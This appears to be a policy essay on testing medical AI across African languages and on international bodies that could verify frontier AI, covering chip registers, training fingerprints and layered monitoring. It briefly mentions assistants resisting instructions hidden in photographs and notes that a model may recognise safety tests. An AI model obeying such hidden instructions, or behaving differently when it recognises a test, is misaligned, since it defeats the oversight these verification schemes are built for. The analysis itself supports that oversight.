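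Giving the model the right guideline helps. For *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) wrote 731 cases in which the American and international editions of a medical reference work disagree. Web search improved the performance of Google's Gemini models on the international advice by 4.2 percentage points, but giving them the guideline itself helped much more. The international edition relies heavily on American, British and European guidelines, so the results provide little evidence about Nigeria.

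### Hausa, Zulu and Kinyarwanda

The best commercial models now lose fairly little accuracy in less widely used languages, but cheaper ones can lose much more. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages, using translations corrected by medical experts. The five commercial models were 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six more widely used languages. For the other nine models, which included medical models, the gap was up to 26.8 points. Across all 14 models, accuracy averaged 15.4 points lower in Swahili than in English, and 28.9 points lower in Zulu.

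An overall score can hide a model's language gap. Two open models, from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, both averaged about 65%, but their language gaps were 26.8 and 9.7 points respectively. A standard that set only an average pass mark would not distinguish between them.

In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models matching questions in English and Hausa about malaria, tuberculosis and sickle cell disease. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop the six-month treatment. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one. The five small models, which can run offline on an ordinary computer, averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The sixth, one of Google's large models, fell only from 2.00 to 1.75.

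With 128 answers, the study can't give precise error rates. The two graders also often disagreed about which answers were harmful, so the small models' rate of harmful answers in the Hausa cases was either 25% or 38%, depending on how the researchers settled the disagreements. But both graders found the same large gap between the small models and the large one. Clinics with poor internet connections may only be able to use the small ones.

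Results from Rwanda are more encouraging. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, had experts grade answers to questions from community health workers. Four models scored an average of only 0.15 points out of 5 lower in Kinyarwanda than in English, and still scored higher than local doctors and nurses. A fifth model, built for medicine, produced unusable answers in Kinyarwanda. The graders seemed to prefer the models' longer answers, though, and the study didn't measure whether the advice improved anyone's health.

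Commercial models also perform worse in some languages than in others. *CURE-Med* (2026) found that they were least accurate in Yoruba and sometimes failed to answer Amharic questions in Amharic. A regulator therefore can't infer a model's performance in one African language from its performance in another.

### Who has the capacity to test?

SC 42, the international AI standards committee, had 48 participating members in 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). ITU has 194 member states, so roughly three-quarters of countries were not participating members of SC 42. Kenya is the only one of the ten members of the network of government AI institutes that is not a high-income economy.

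The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, compares 24 countries in more detail. Researchers used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has a national AI safety institute. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators and gave each a tier from S (the highest) to D. They describe the top two tiers, S and A, as "relatively stable arrangements".

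| Indicator | Share of the 24 countries in the top two tiers |
|---|---|
| Writing and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Independent verification of compliance | More than 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Recognition of foreign certificates and cross-border enforcement | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | About a quarter |

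A country could reach a high tier for standards without having a laboratory to test models. Tier A requires published national AI standards, which can be copies of international ones, and a participating seat in SC 42. It also requires one further item, which can be a certification or testing scheme or just a work plan.

The 13 high-income countries scored substantially higher overall than the other 11. Only three of those 11 (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) were lower-middle- or low-income, too few to represent the poorer half of the world. The researchers also chose countries partly because public information was available, so the real gap may be wider. Two Chinese institutions led the writing, companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed, and China was among the countries assessed.

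### Relying on another regulator

Under regulatory reliance, a regulator gives weight to another regulator's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision, which distinguishes reliance from mutual recognition. Rich countries use reliance too. Since January 2024, Britain has had a faster approval route for medicines that regulators elsewhere, such as in the EU, Japan and the United States, have already approved.

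Suppose Britain has assessed company B's intake assistant, and Malawi's regulator wants to use the result. The regulator should ask for the full report, because a certificate wouldn't show which patients or languages the British tested. It then has to confirm that B is offering Malawi the same product. This is fairly simple for a pill with a fixed recipe, but in Malawi B might run the assistant on a cheaper version of company A's model to keep the price down.

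The regulator can then decide which findings to accept. The examples below are illustrative.

| British finding | What Malawi could do |
|---|---|
| B protects patients' data on its servers | Accept it if Malawian data go to the same servers |
| The assistant resists instructions hidden in photographs | Accept it if the version and filters are the same |
| It misses 2% of emergencies described in English | Repeat the test in Chichewa |
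| Its advice matches British guidelines | Compare it with Malawi's guidelines and drug supplies |

Under a 1998 international guideline, drug regulators can similarly ask for a "bridging study", a smaller trial in the new region, when they doubt that foreign results apply there. WHO has applied the idea to AI. In 2021 it recommended software that looks for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, and it helped publish a toolkit for setting the software's threshold locally, because the same threshold can perform differently in different populations.

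A local test need not cost much. Rutunda and colleagues paid expert graders $9.17 per assessment, so two graders for each of 300 answers would cost about $5,500. If the graders found no dangerous answers, Malawi could be 95% confident that the rate of such answers was below 1%. Checking every answer after release would cost far more. Rutunda and colleagues estimate a cost of more than $13 million a year if each of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers asked one question per working day, even at a tenth of the price per assessment. Checking one answer in a hundred at that lower price would cost about $130,000 a year.

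The questions have to come from local practice. Machine translation of a foreign test is cheaper, but *HealMed* found that expert corrections changed scores in Thai, Swahili and Zulu by 3.8 to 5.8 points on average, about as much as the whole score gap between languages for the best models. The answer key may need changing too. Researchers adapting an American health benchmark for Japan found a criterion about using a strong steroid without supervision, although the drug requires a prescription there (*Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025)).

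The test also should not simply reward agreement with local doctors. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) notes that prescriptions partly reflect which drugs are available and affordable, so a model that copies them may learn to treat those limits as good medical practice.

### WHO prequalification

Reliance still requires each country to study a report. WHO prequalification centralizes more of the work. It began in 1987 with vaccines, and WHO extended it to medicines in 2001 and later to diagnostic tests.

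A manufacturer applies to WHO and sends evidence of its product's quality, safety and efficacy. Assessors, many of them from national regulators, review the evidence, and inspectors visit the factory. For many diagnostic tests, a laboratory also measures performance independently. If the product passes, WHO adds it to a public list. WHO also reviews later changes to the product and can remove it from the list. In 2004 it removed several generic HIV drugs after inspectors found problems in the studies that compared them with the original brands.

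The list has no legal force of its own, but UNICEF and other large buyers use it to decide what to purchase, so a manufacturer that ignores it can lose a big market. If the manufacturer consents, national regulators can also use WHO's confidential reports to make their own decisions, which they aim to do within 90 days.

There is some evidence that prequalification works. When WHO surveyed malaria medicines in six African countries for a 2011 report, 28.5% of the 267 samples it fully tested failed, compared with fewer than 4% of the prequalified ones. Better manufacturers may be more likely to apply, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the programme, but a buyer who used the list would still have got medicine that failed much less often.

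To be useful, a list of LMMs would have to name the model version, the use and the languages tested. An entry could read "approved for triage in Swahili and English", for example, because "approved for health care" would be too broad. WHO would also need a quick procedure for updates, because a review of a medicine can take more than a year and a maker may release two new models in that time. WHO could repeat an agreed test for small updates and suspend the listing if the maker changed the model without notice.

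Buyers' limited power is a harder problem, because UNICEF can refuse to buy an unlisted vaccine, but a patient can open a free chatbot that no ministry has bought. Prequalification would therefore work best for purchased products like B's intake assistant. WHO already suggests that countries without strong regulators use public purchasing to demand external audits, quality assurance and transparency about training data. Small countries could make these demands harder to ignore by buying together.

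### Shared testing laboratories

A shared laboratory would let countries test models on their own questions instead of depending on what Britain or WHO chose to test. It would save money mainly by spreading the fixed costs. Suppose the engineers and software cost $1 million a year, and local questions and graders cost another $50,000 per country. Twenty countries working separately would pay $21 million a year in total. With one shared laboratory, they would pay $2 million, or $100,000 each.

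The tests can run on computers anywhere, but the people who write the questions and grade the answers need to know the local languages and clinics. The Rwandan study shows that this can be done. In three weeks, 101 community health workers recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda, and nurses accepted 5,609 of them. The laboratory should keep some of its questions secret.

It also needs access to the models and notice of new versions. A developer may not bother to cooperate with one small country, but twenty countries together could make access a condition of public contracts. Members should also be able to inspect the software and rerun tests, since one faulty program could give all of them the same wrong result. The World Internet Conference recommends low-cost tools, materials in local languages and long-term technical support. It would judge such projects by whether people use, maintain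 and update the tools, which is a better measure than the number of workshops held.

### Would strict standards keep out local developers?

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the OECD countries, according to a trial report by Agweyu and colleagues. A standard that blocks an imperfect tool may therefore leave a patient with no advice. Models can also be much cheaper than nurses. In Rwanda, a model's answer cost less than half a cent, while a nurse's cost $3.80.

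The cost of compliance can also favour large companies. If certification costs $500,000, a multinational that serves 50,000 clinics pays $10 per clinic, while a local firm that serves 50 pays $10,000 per clinic. WHO had the same concern about assessing every general model.

But the Hausa results are a strong reason not to exempt cheap models, because those models gave the harmful answers. A lower standard for poor countries would also put at risk the patients least able to get a second opinion. It would be better to keep the limit on dangerous errors and reduce the cost of proving compliance. Donors or governments could pay for the tests, and the laboratory could publish practice questions so that small firms can find faults early.

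A demanding standard can help cheaper producers, as it did with medicines. Generic manufacturers in India used prequalification and a similar American procedure to prove the quality of their HIV drugs, and from 2006 they supplied more than 80% of the HIV drugs that donors bought for developing countries. Without that proof, buyers would have had less reason to trust them over well-known brands.

Local AI developers might benefit in the same way, since the models that handle Hausa best would score highest on a test in Hausa. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports that training on medical data in many languages improved models' average performance by nearly 40%, and more than tripled it in some low-resource languages. A small developer could also limit what its product does, so that it would need to pass only the tests for that use. For example, an offline tool could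 recognise a few common questions and show answers that Nigerian doctors had already written in Hausa.

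## Could an international body set standards and verify them?

A laboratory shared by twenty countries could test the models they buy, but it couldn't inspect a company that refused to cooperate or make that company's government act. In September 2026 a group of national leaders asked the members of the United Nations to consider a stronger institution.

### The September 2026 call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, started the initiative. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), calls on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. It calls on governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to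 expertise and trusted evaluation. It also calls on UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Enabling verification is a weaker role than some reports describe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, wrote that the body would verify compliance. A body that only enables verification might publish test methods and accredit laboratories, and leave the inspections to governments.

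Reports also differ on how many leaders signed, partly because the list stayed open. At the launch on 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included two from Finland and the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries plus the Commission. Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore had signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not.

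Malcolm Langford, a law professor in Oslo, said Støre's call on AI contains no treaty, obligation or sanctions, and is a promise to want rules rather than the rules themselves (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, welcomed that week's appeals at the UN but wanted practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

Both criticisms are fair, but the signatories can act without waiting for a new institution. The Commission can already demand evidence from developers and restrict their models, and Australia is planning similar duties. If all the signatories required the same tests before sale, a common standard would cover a market of more than half a billion people.

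### Four existing bodies

Proposals for a global AI body usually borrow from one of four existing ones, which work quite differently.

| Body | Whom it checks | Evidence it sees | What follows a failure | What AI could borrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | States, at their nuclear sites | Accounts of nuclear material, measurements, cameras and seals | A report to the UN Security Council | Tracking a scarce physical input |
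| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | National aviation regulators | Laws, staffing, licensing records and site visits | A public warning, after which other countries may restrict flights | Auditing regulators instead of companies |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Countries' controls on money laundering | Laws, case statistics and interviews | Public listing, which makes banks wary | Pressure without a treaty |
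| International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) | Nobody | None; companies send evidence to national regulators | Each regulator decides | Shared technical requirements |

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors compare these declarations with their own measurements to check whether a "significant quantity" is missing, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. This works best at declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a research centre they had visited regularly. Governments then agreed on a protocol that lets inspectors visit more places, though each state can choose whether to join it.

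Detection also doesn't guarantee a remedy. In 1993 the IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council for refusing inspections, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The United States and China could veto any Security Council penalty for their own AI programmes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five nuclear powers it recognises, including both of these countries, from full safeguards. An AI treaty with the same exemption would exempt most frontier developers from full checks.

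ICAO has a lighter task because it leaves each country to inspect its own airlines. Its auditors check whether the national regulator has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines. In 2015 ICAO publicly warned that Thailand's regulator had a serious safety problem. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines that year, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand set up a new regulator and reassessed its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017.

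This approach suits AI because an international body could never employ enough people to test every model. It could instead check whether the regulator in each company's home country has staff who can interpret the company's test results and the legal power to stop a release. But a foreign government can refuse an airline landing rights, while an AI company can reach customers in that country over the internet. ICAO also audits against detailed technical standards that took decades to develop, and frontier AI has few such standards.

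The FATF is not based on a treaty. Experts from other countries review a country's laws and whether they work in practice, and the FATF publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses. Banks then treat business there as riskier. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, found that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. A drop that large gives governments a good reason to comply, but it also harms people who had no part in the failure, often in poor countries.

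Listing is a weaker threat to a country that others can't do without. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest mark for identifying the real owners of companies. One low mark isn't enough for listing, and the United States has never been on the list. Even if it had been listed, few banks could have stopped dealing in dollars. A public list of countries with weak AI oversight would also be a weaker threat to the United States if hospitals everywhere already depended on American models.

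The ICH, which wrote the 1998 guideline on bridging studies, comes closest to what WHO wanted for medical products. Regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States founded it in 1990 so that companies wouldn't have to repeat trials for each market. China's regulator joined in 2017. Industry experts help write the guidelines, but only regulators give the final approval, and each regulator still decides which drugs to allow. An AI version could specify what evidence a triage assistant needs, such as a trial with real users and error rates for each language. American and Chinese regulators already cooperate this way on drugs, so they might accept a similar arrangement for medical AI even while they disagree about frontier models. Such an arrangement would not address a dangerous model that nobody submits for approval.

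### Jurisdictional certification

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. The proposal combines audits of regulators, as in aviation, with trade penalties. It covers only civilian AI, since governments are unlikely to open military projects to outsiders.

Suppose company A is based in a country that wants a certificate. The international body first sets minimum standards, such as testing models before release to see whether they help with biological weapons. A's country writes these standards into its law and gives a regulator the power to license and inspect developers. The regulator then examines A and any confidential evidence.

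The organisation audits the regulator. It might read a sample of licensing decisions, interview staff and check whether the regulator has ever refused a release. If the regulator passes, the whole country gets a certificate, and A needs no separate international inspection. If it fails, the country has to correct the problems or lose its certificate.

Members would enforce certification through trade restrictions. They would ban imports of goods that contain AI, or were made with it, from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. A company would then have a reason to lobby its own government for adequate oversight, because it would lose customers if that government's regulator failed an audit.

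The threat of a ban works only if enough countries join. Suppose a country gains $2 billion a year from lax rules, and its AI companies earn $3 billion a year in profit from exports. If certified countries buy half of those exports, a ban costs it $1.5 billion, so it has no financial reason to join. If they buy more than two-thirds, a ban costs it more than it gains from lax rules, so it is better off joining. The first few members would bear the costs of a ban without changing much, but each new member would increase the pressure on countries that haven't joined.

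World trade law might allow such a ban. The United States allowed shrimp imports only from countries it had certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's appeals body objected to how the United States applied the rule, because it treated some countries unfairly and required them to adopt essentially the American programme. The United States then accepted comparable programmes and tried to negotiate an agreement, and in 2001 the appeals body upheld the revised rule. Certified countries would similarly have to give every country a fair chance to qualify.

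The ban would be much harder to enforce for AI than for shrimp. An uncertified model might have written part of a car's software, designed a drug or translated an instruction manual, and customs officers couldn't tell. If members applied the ban literally, they might soon have to block almost everything from an uncertified country. They could start by banning only direct access to uncertified models and government purchases of products built on them. Members would also have to enforce the ban against powerful countries. If the European Union blocked American models, European companies would lose tools they use every day, and the United States could retaliate.

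Chips offer better leverage. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands signed the September call. But those machines contain American parts, so the Dutch government could withhold them much more easily with American support than against American wishes.

### Counting chips

The other route is to inspect AI development directly. In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a far more detailed and restrictive version. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

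Under that draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so it would stop developers from training new frontier models with current methods. Anyone who owned chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The draft would also prohibit some research, because better methods could make the computing limits useless.

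Chips can play the role of plutonium because large training runs need so many of them. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, takes:

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

That is about 97 days for 30,000 chips. With cooling, they might draw 42 megawatts, as much as 35,000 American homes. A government could find such a site from its power supply and from satellite pictures. A run of 10²⁴ operations is much easier to hide, because 1,000 chips could finish it in a month. A group of 16 chips would need about five years, which gives some reason for a limit of 16.

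Inspectors could check declared chips by sampling. Suppose a data centre lists 100,000 chips, and the owner has secretly moved 2% of them elsewhere. An inspector who looks for 150 randomly chosen serial numbers has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). But a small discrepancy can matter in a large country. If 20,000 of a country's million H100s are missing, they could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days.

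Sampling can't find chips that were never on the list. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. Their median estimate was 140,000. An accurate register would therefore have to start at the few factories that make the chips and record every sale.

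### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors can't tell from a chip's location whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training without publishing the model. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the parameters it is working on and record a short digital fingerprint of that snapshot. The developer would keep the data, code and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would later pick some chips, compare their fingerprints with the developer's records, and repeat small parts of the calculation. If a developer claimed to have trained a small model but had really trained a large one, the fingerprints wouldn't match.

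*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader verification system, with six largely independent layers, for projects that use thousands of high-end chips. One layer uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Such a system could check whether companies follow a rule against widely deploying a powerful model before someone has evaluated its risks.

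Several layers of verification are useful because each can fail. If each of the six layers had an even chance of catching a particular violation, and they were independent, all six would miss it only once in 64 times. But a secret site with undeclared chips and no monitoring devices would escape all three hardware layers. The three layers that depend on people would then all miss it once in eight times, assuming that anyone who knew about the site could safely report it.

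Parts of this system did not yet exist in 2025, and nobody had tested some of the others against a determined state, so Baker and colleagues also list research problems to solve. This work could begin before any treaty, because governments need to know what a treaty could verify before they negotiate one. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies called for similar work, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, who disagreed a few months later about using perplexity as a limit.

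### What inspectors would still miss

Better training methods gradually weaken any limit based on computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years. The treaty body would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspecting more sites, including some at universities and ordinary businesses.

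The ideas behind these methods are even harder to inspect, because a researcher can take them to another country without taking any files. A model's parameters can be copied onto a few hard drives. Even agreed safety tests would have a weakness, because a model may recognise them.

Under the September call, states would meet when models cross capability thresholds, so someone would have to detect the crossing. Governments would need to agree on a test, when companies must run it (including on models they use only internally), and whether a company's own result is enough to call a meeting. A false alarm might cause minor diplomatic embarrassment, while a missed crossing could leave governments unaware of a model that helps people build weapons. It would therefore be better to require less evidence for calling a meeting than for imposing penalties.

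Most of these problems concern rare, catastrophic risks. A body that only checked company B's discharge-letter tool would not need chip registers or satellite images.

### What governments want

On 23 September 2026, two days after the call, France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The American government had already objected in its 2025 AI Action Plan that many international efforts promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

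The United States also has more to lose from inspections than most countries, because its companies hold the most valuable secrets. But it belongs to the network of government AI institutes that writes testing guidance, and it has agreed with China on an incident channel. It seems to object mainly to an authority that could overrule the US government, so it could still accept shared test methods and perhaps voluntary audits.

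China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and emphasised access to AI for developing countries. That appeals to governments that have little say in bodies led by rich countries. But support for a UN framework doesn't show that China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. An offer to open one site would be better evidence of that than another statement of principle.

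Britain hadn't signed the September call by the next day, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. In November, Britain and Norway agreed to share good practice on testing and promote compatible international rules, but the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also from November, accepts that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

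On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The UN already has an independent scientific panel on AI, which published an account of OpenAI's July intrusion as the General Assembly opened, but the panel can't order a company to hand over its logs.

A year is a short time to agree on a treaty. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953, the IAEA began work in 1957, and the treaty that requires most states to accept full safeguards took effect only in 1970. Frontier models could change a great deal in that time. Governments moved faster with the FATF, which they founded without a treaty in July 1989. It published its first 40 recommendations the following April, though its first public list of uncooperative countries took another ten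 years. Guterres could therefore plausibly get agreed standards by late 2027 if he doesn't insist on a treaty, but independent oversight with real consequences would probably take longer.

### What companies ask for

Several company leaders told the Security Council they wanted international rules, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and for fast incident reporting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments.

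Amodei's approach lets rivals agree on a narrow ban without trusting each other about everything else, but even that ban would be difficult to verify. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and still has no inspectors. Negotiators worked on a verification protocol for years, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it thought inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without reliably catching cheats. AI companies would raise the same objection about their training methods.

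OpenAI has also proposed an international forum led by the United States. American leadership could make Washington more willing to take part, and American companies have much of the knowledge the forum would need. But China would be less likely to accept the forum's decisions, and countries that only buy models might see it as serving the sellers. The forum could still draft test methods for ICAO-style auditors to use later, if other countries were free to revise them.

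Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Council that the greatest danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted more open-source AI and suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do. Those records would help victims investigate an incident like the one at his company, but wider access to models would make a chip-based treaty harder to enforce. Hugging Face hosts open models, so Delangue has a commercial interest in their use too.

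### Who would control the inspectors?

A body with the power to stop dangerous models could also stop harmless ones. A developer with friends on the governing board might get its own model approved quickly while the board delayed a competitor's. Like private auditors, the body would struggle to find experts without ties to the developers. The ICH's rule that only regulators approve the final text is a sensible protection. It would work better if the body also published the reasons for its decisions and barred inspectors from working for a company for a few years after inspecting it.

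Morten Goodwin, an AI professor in Norway, told Eriksen that he supports regulating large technology companies but thinks Europe should also innovate more, because a European leader's signature doesn't control what an American company develops. Countries with successful developers of their own would have more influence over an international standard and more staff able to check whether companies meet it.

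Governments may also suspect inspectors of spying. In the 1990s the United States used a UN weapons inspection mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, and the mission lost much of its credibility when this became public in 1999. An inspection of an AI data centre could reveal a country's military plans as well as a company's methods. Monitoring devices that report only one agreed fact, such as whether a training run exceeded a limit, would reveal less than an on-site inspection by engineers.

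Chips that report to an international body create a further danger if the body can also switch them off. Whoever controlled that command could shut down another country's hospitals, banks or armed forces. Baker and colleagues warn that verification needs safeguards against abuse and concentrated power. One safeguard would be devices that can report but can't disable anything. If governments insisted on an off switch, the designers could require several rival states to approve each use, although the body might then be unable to act if one of those states was the violator.
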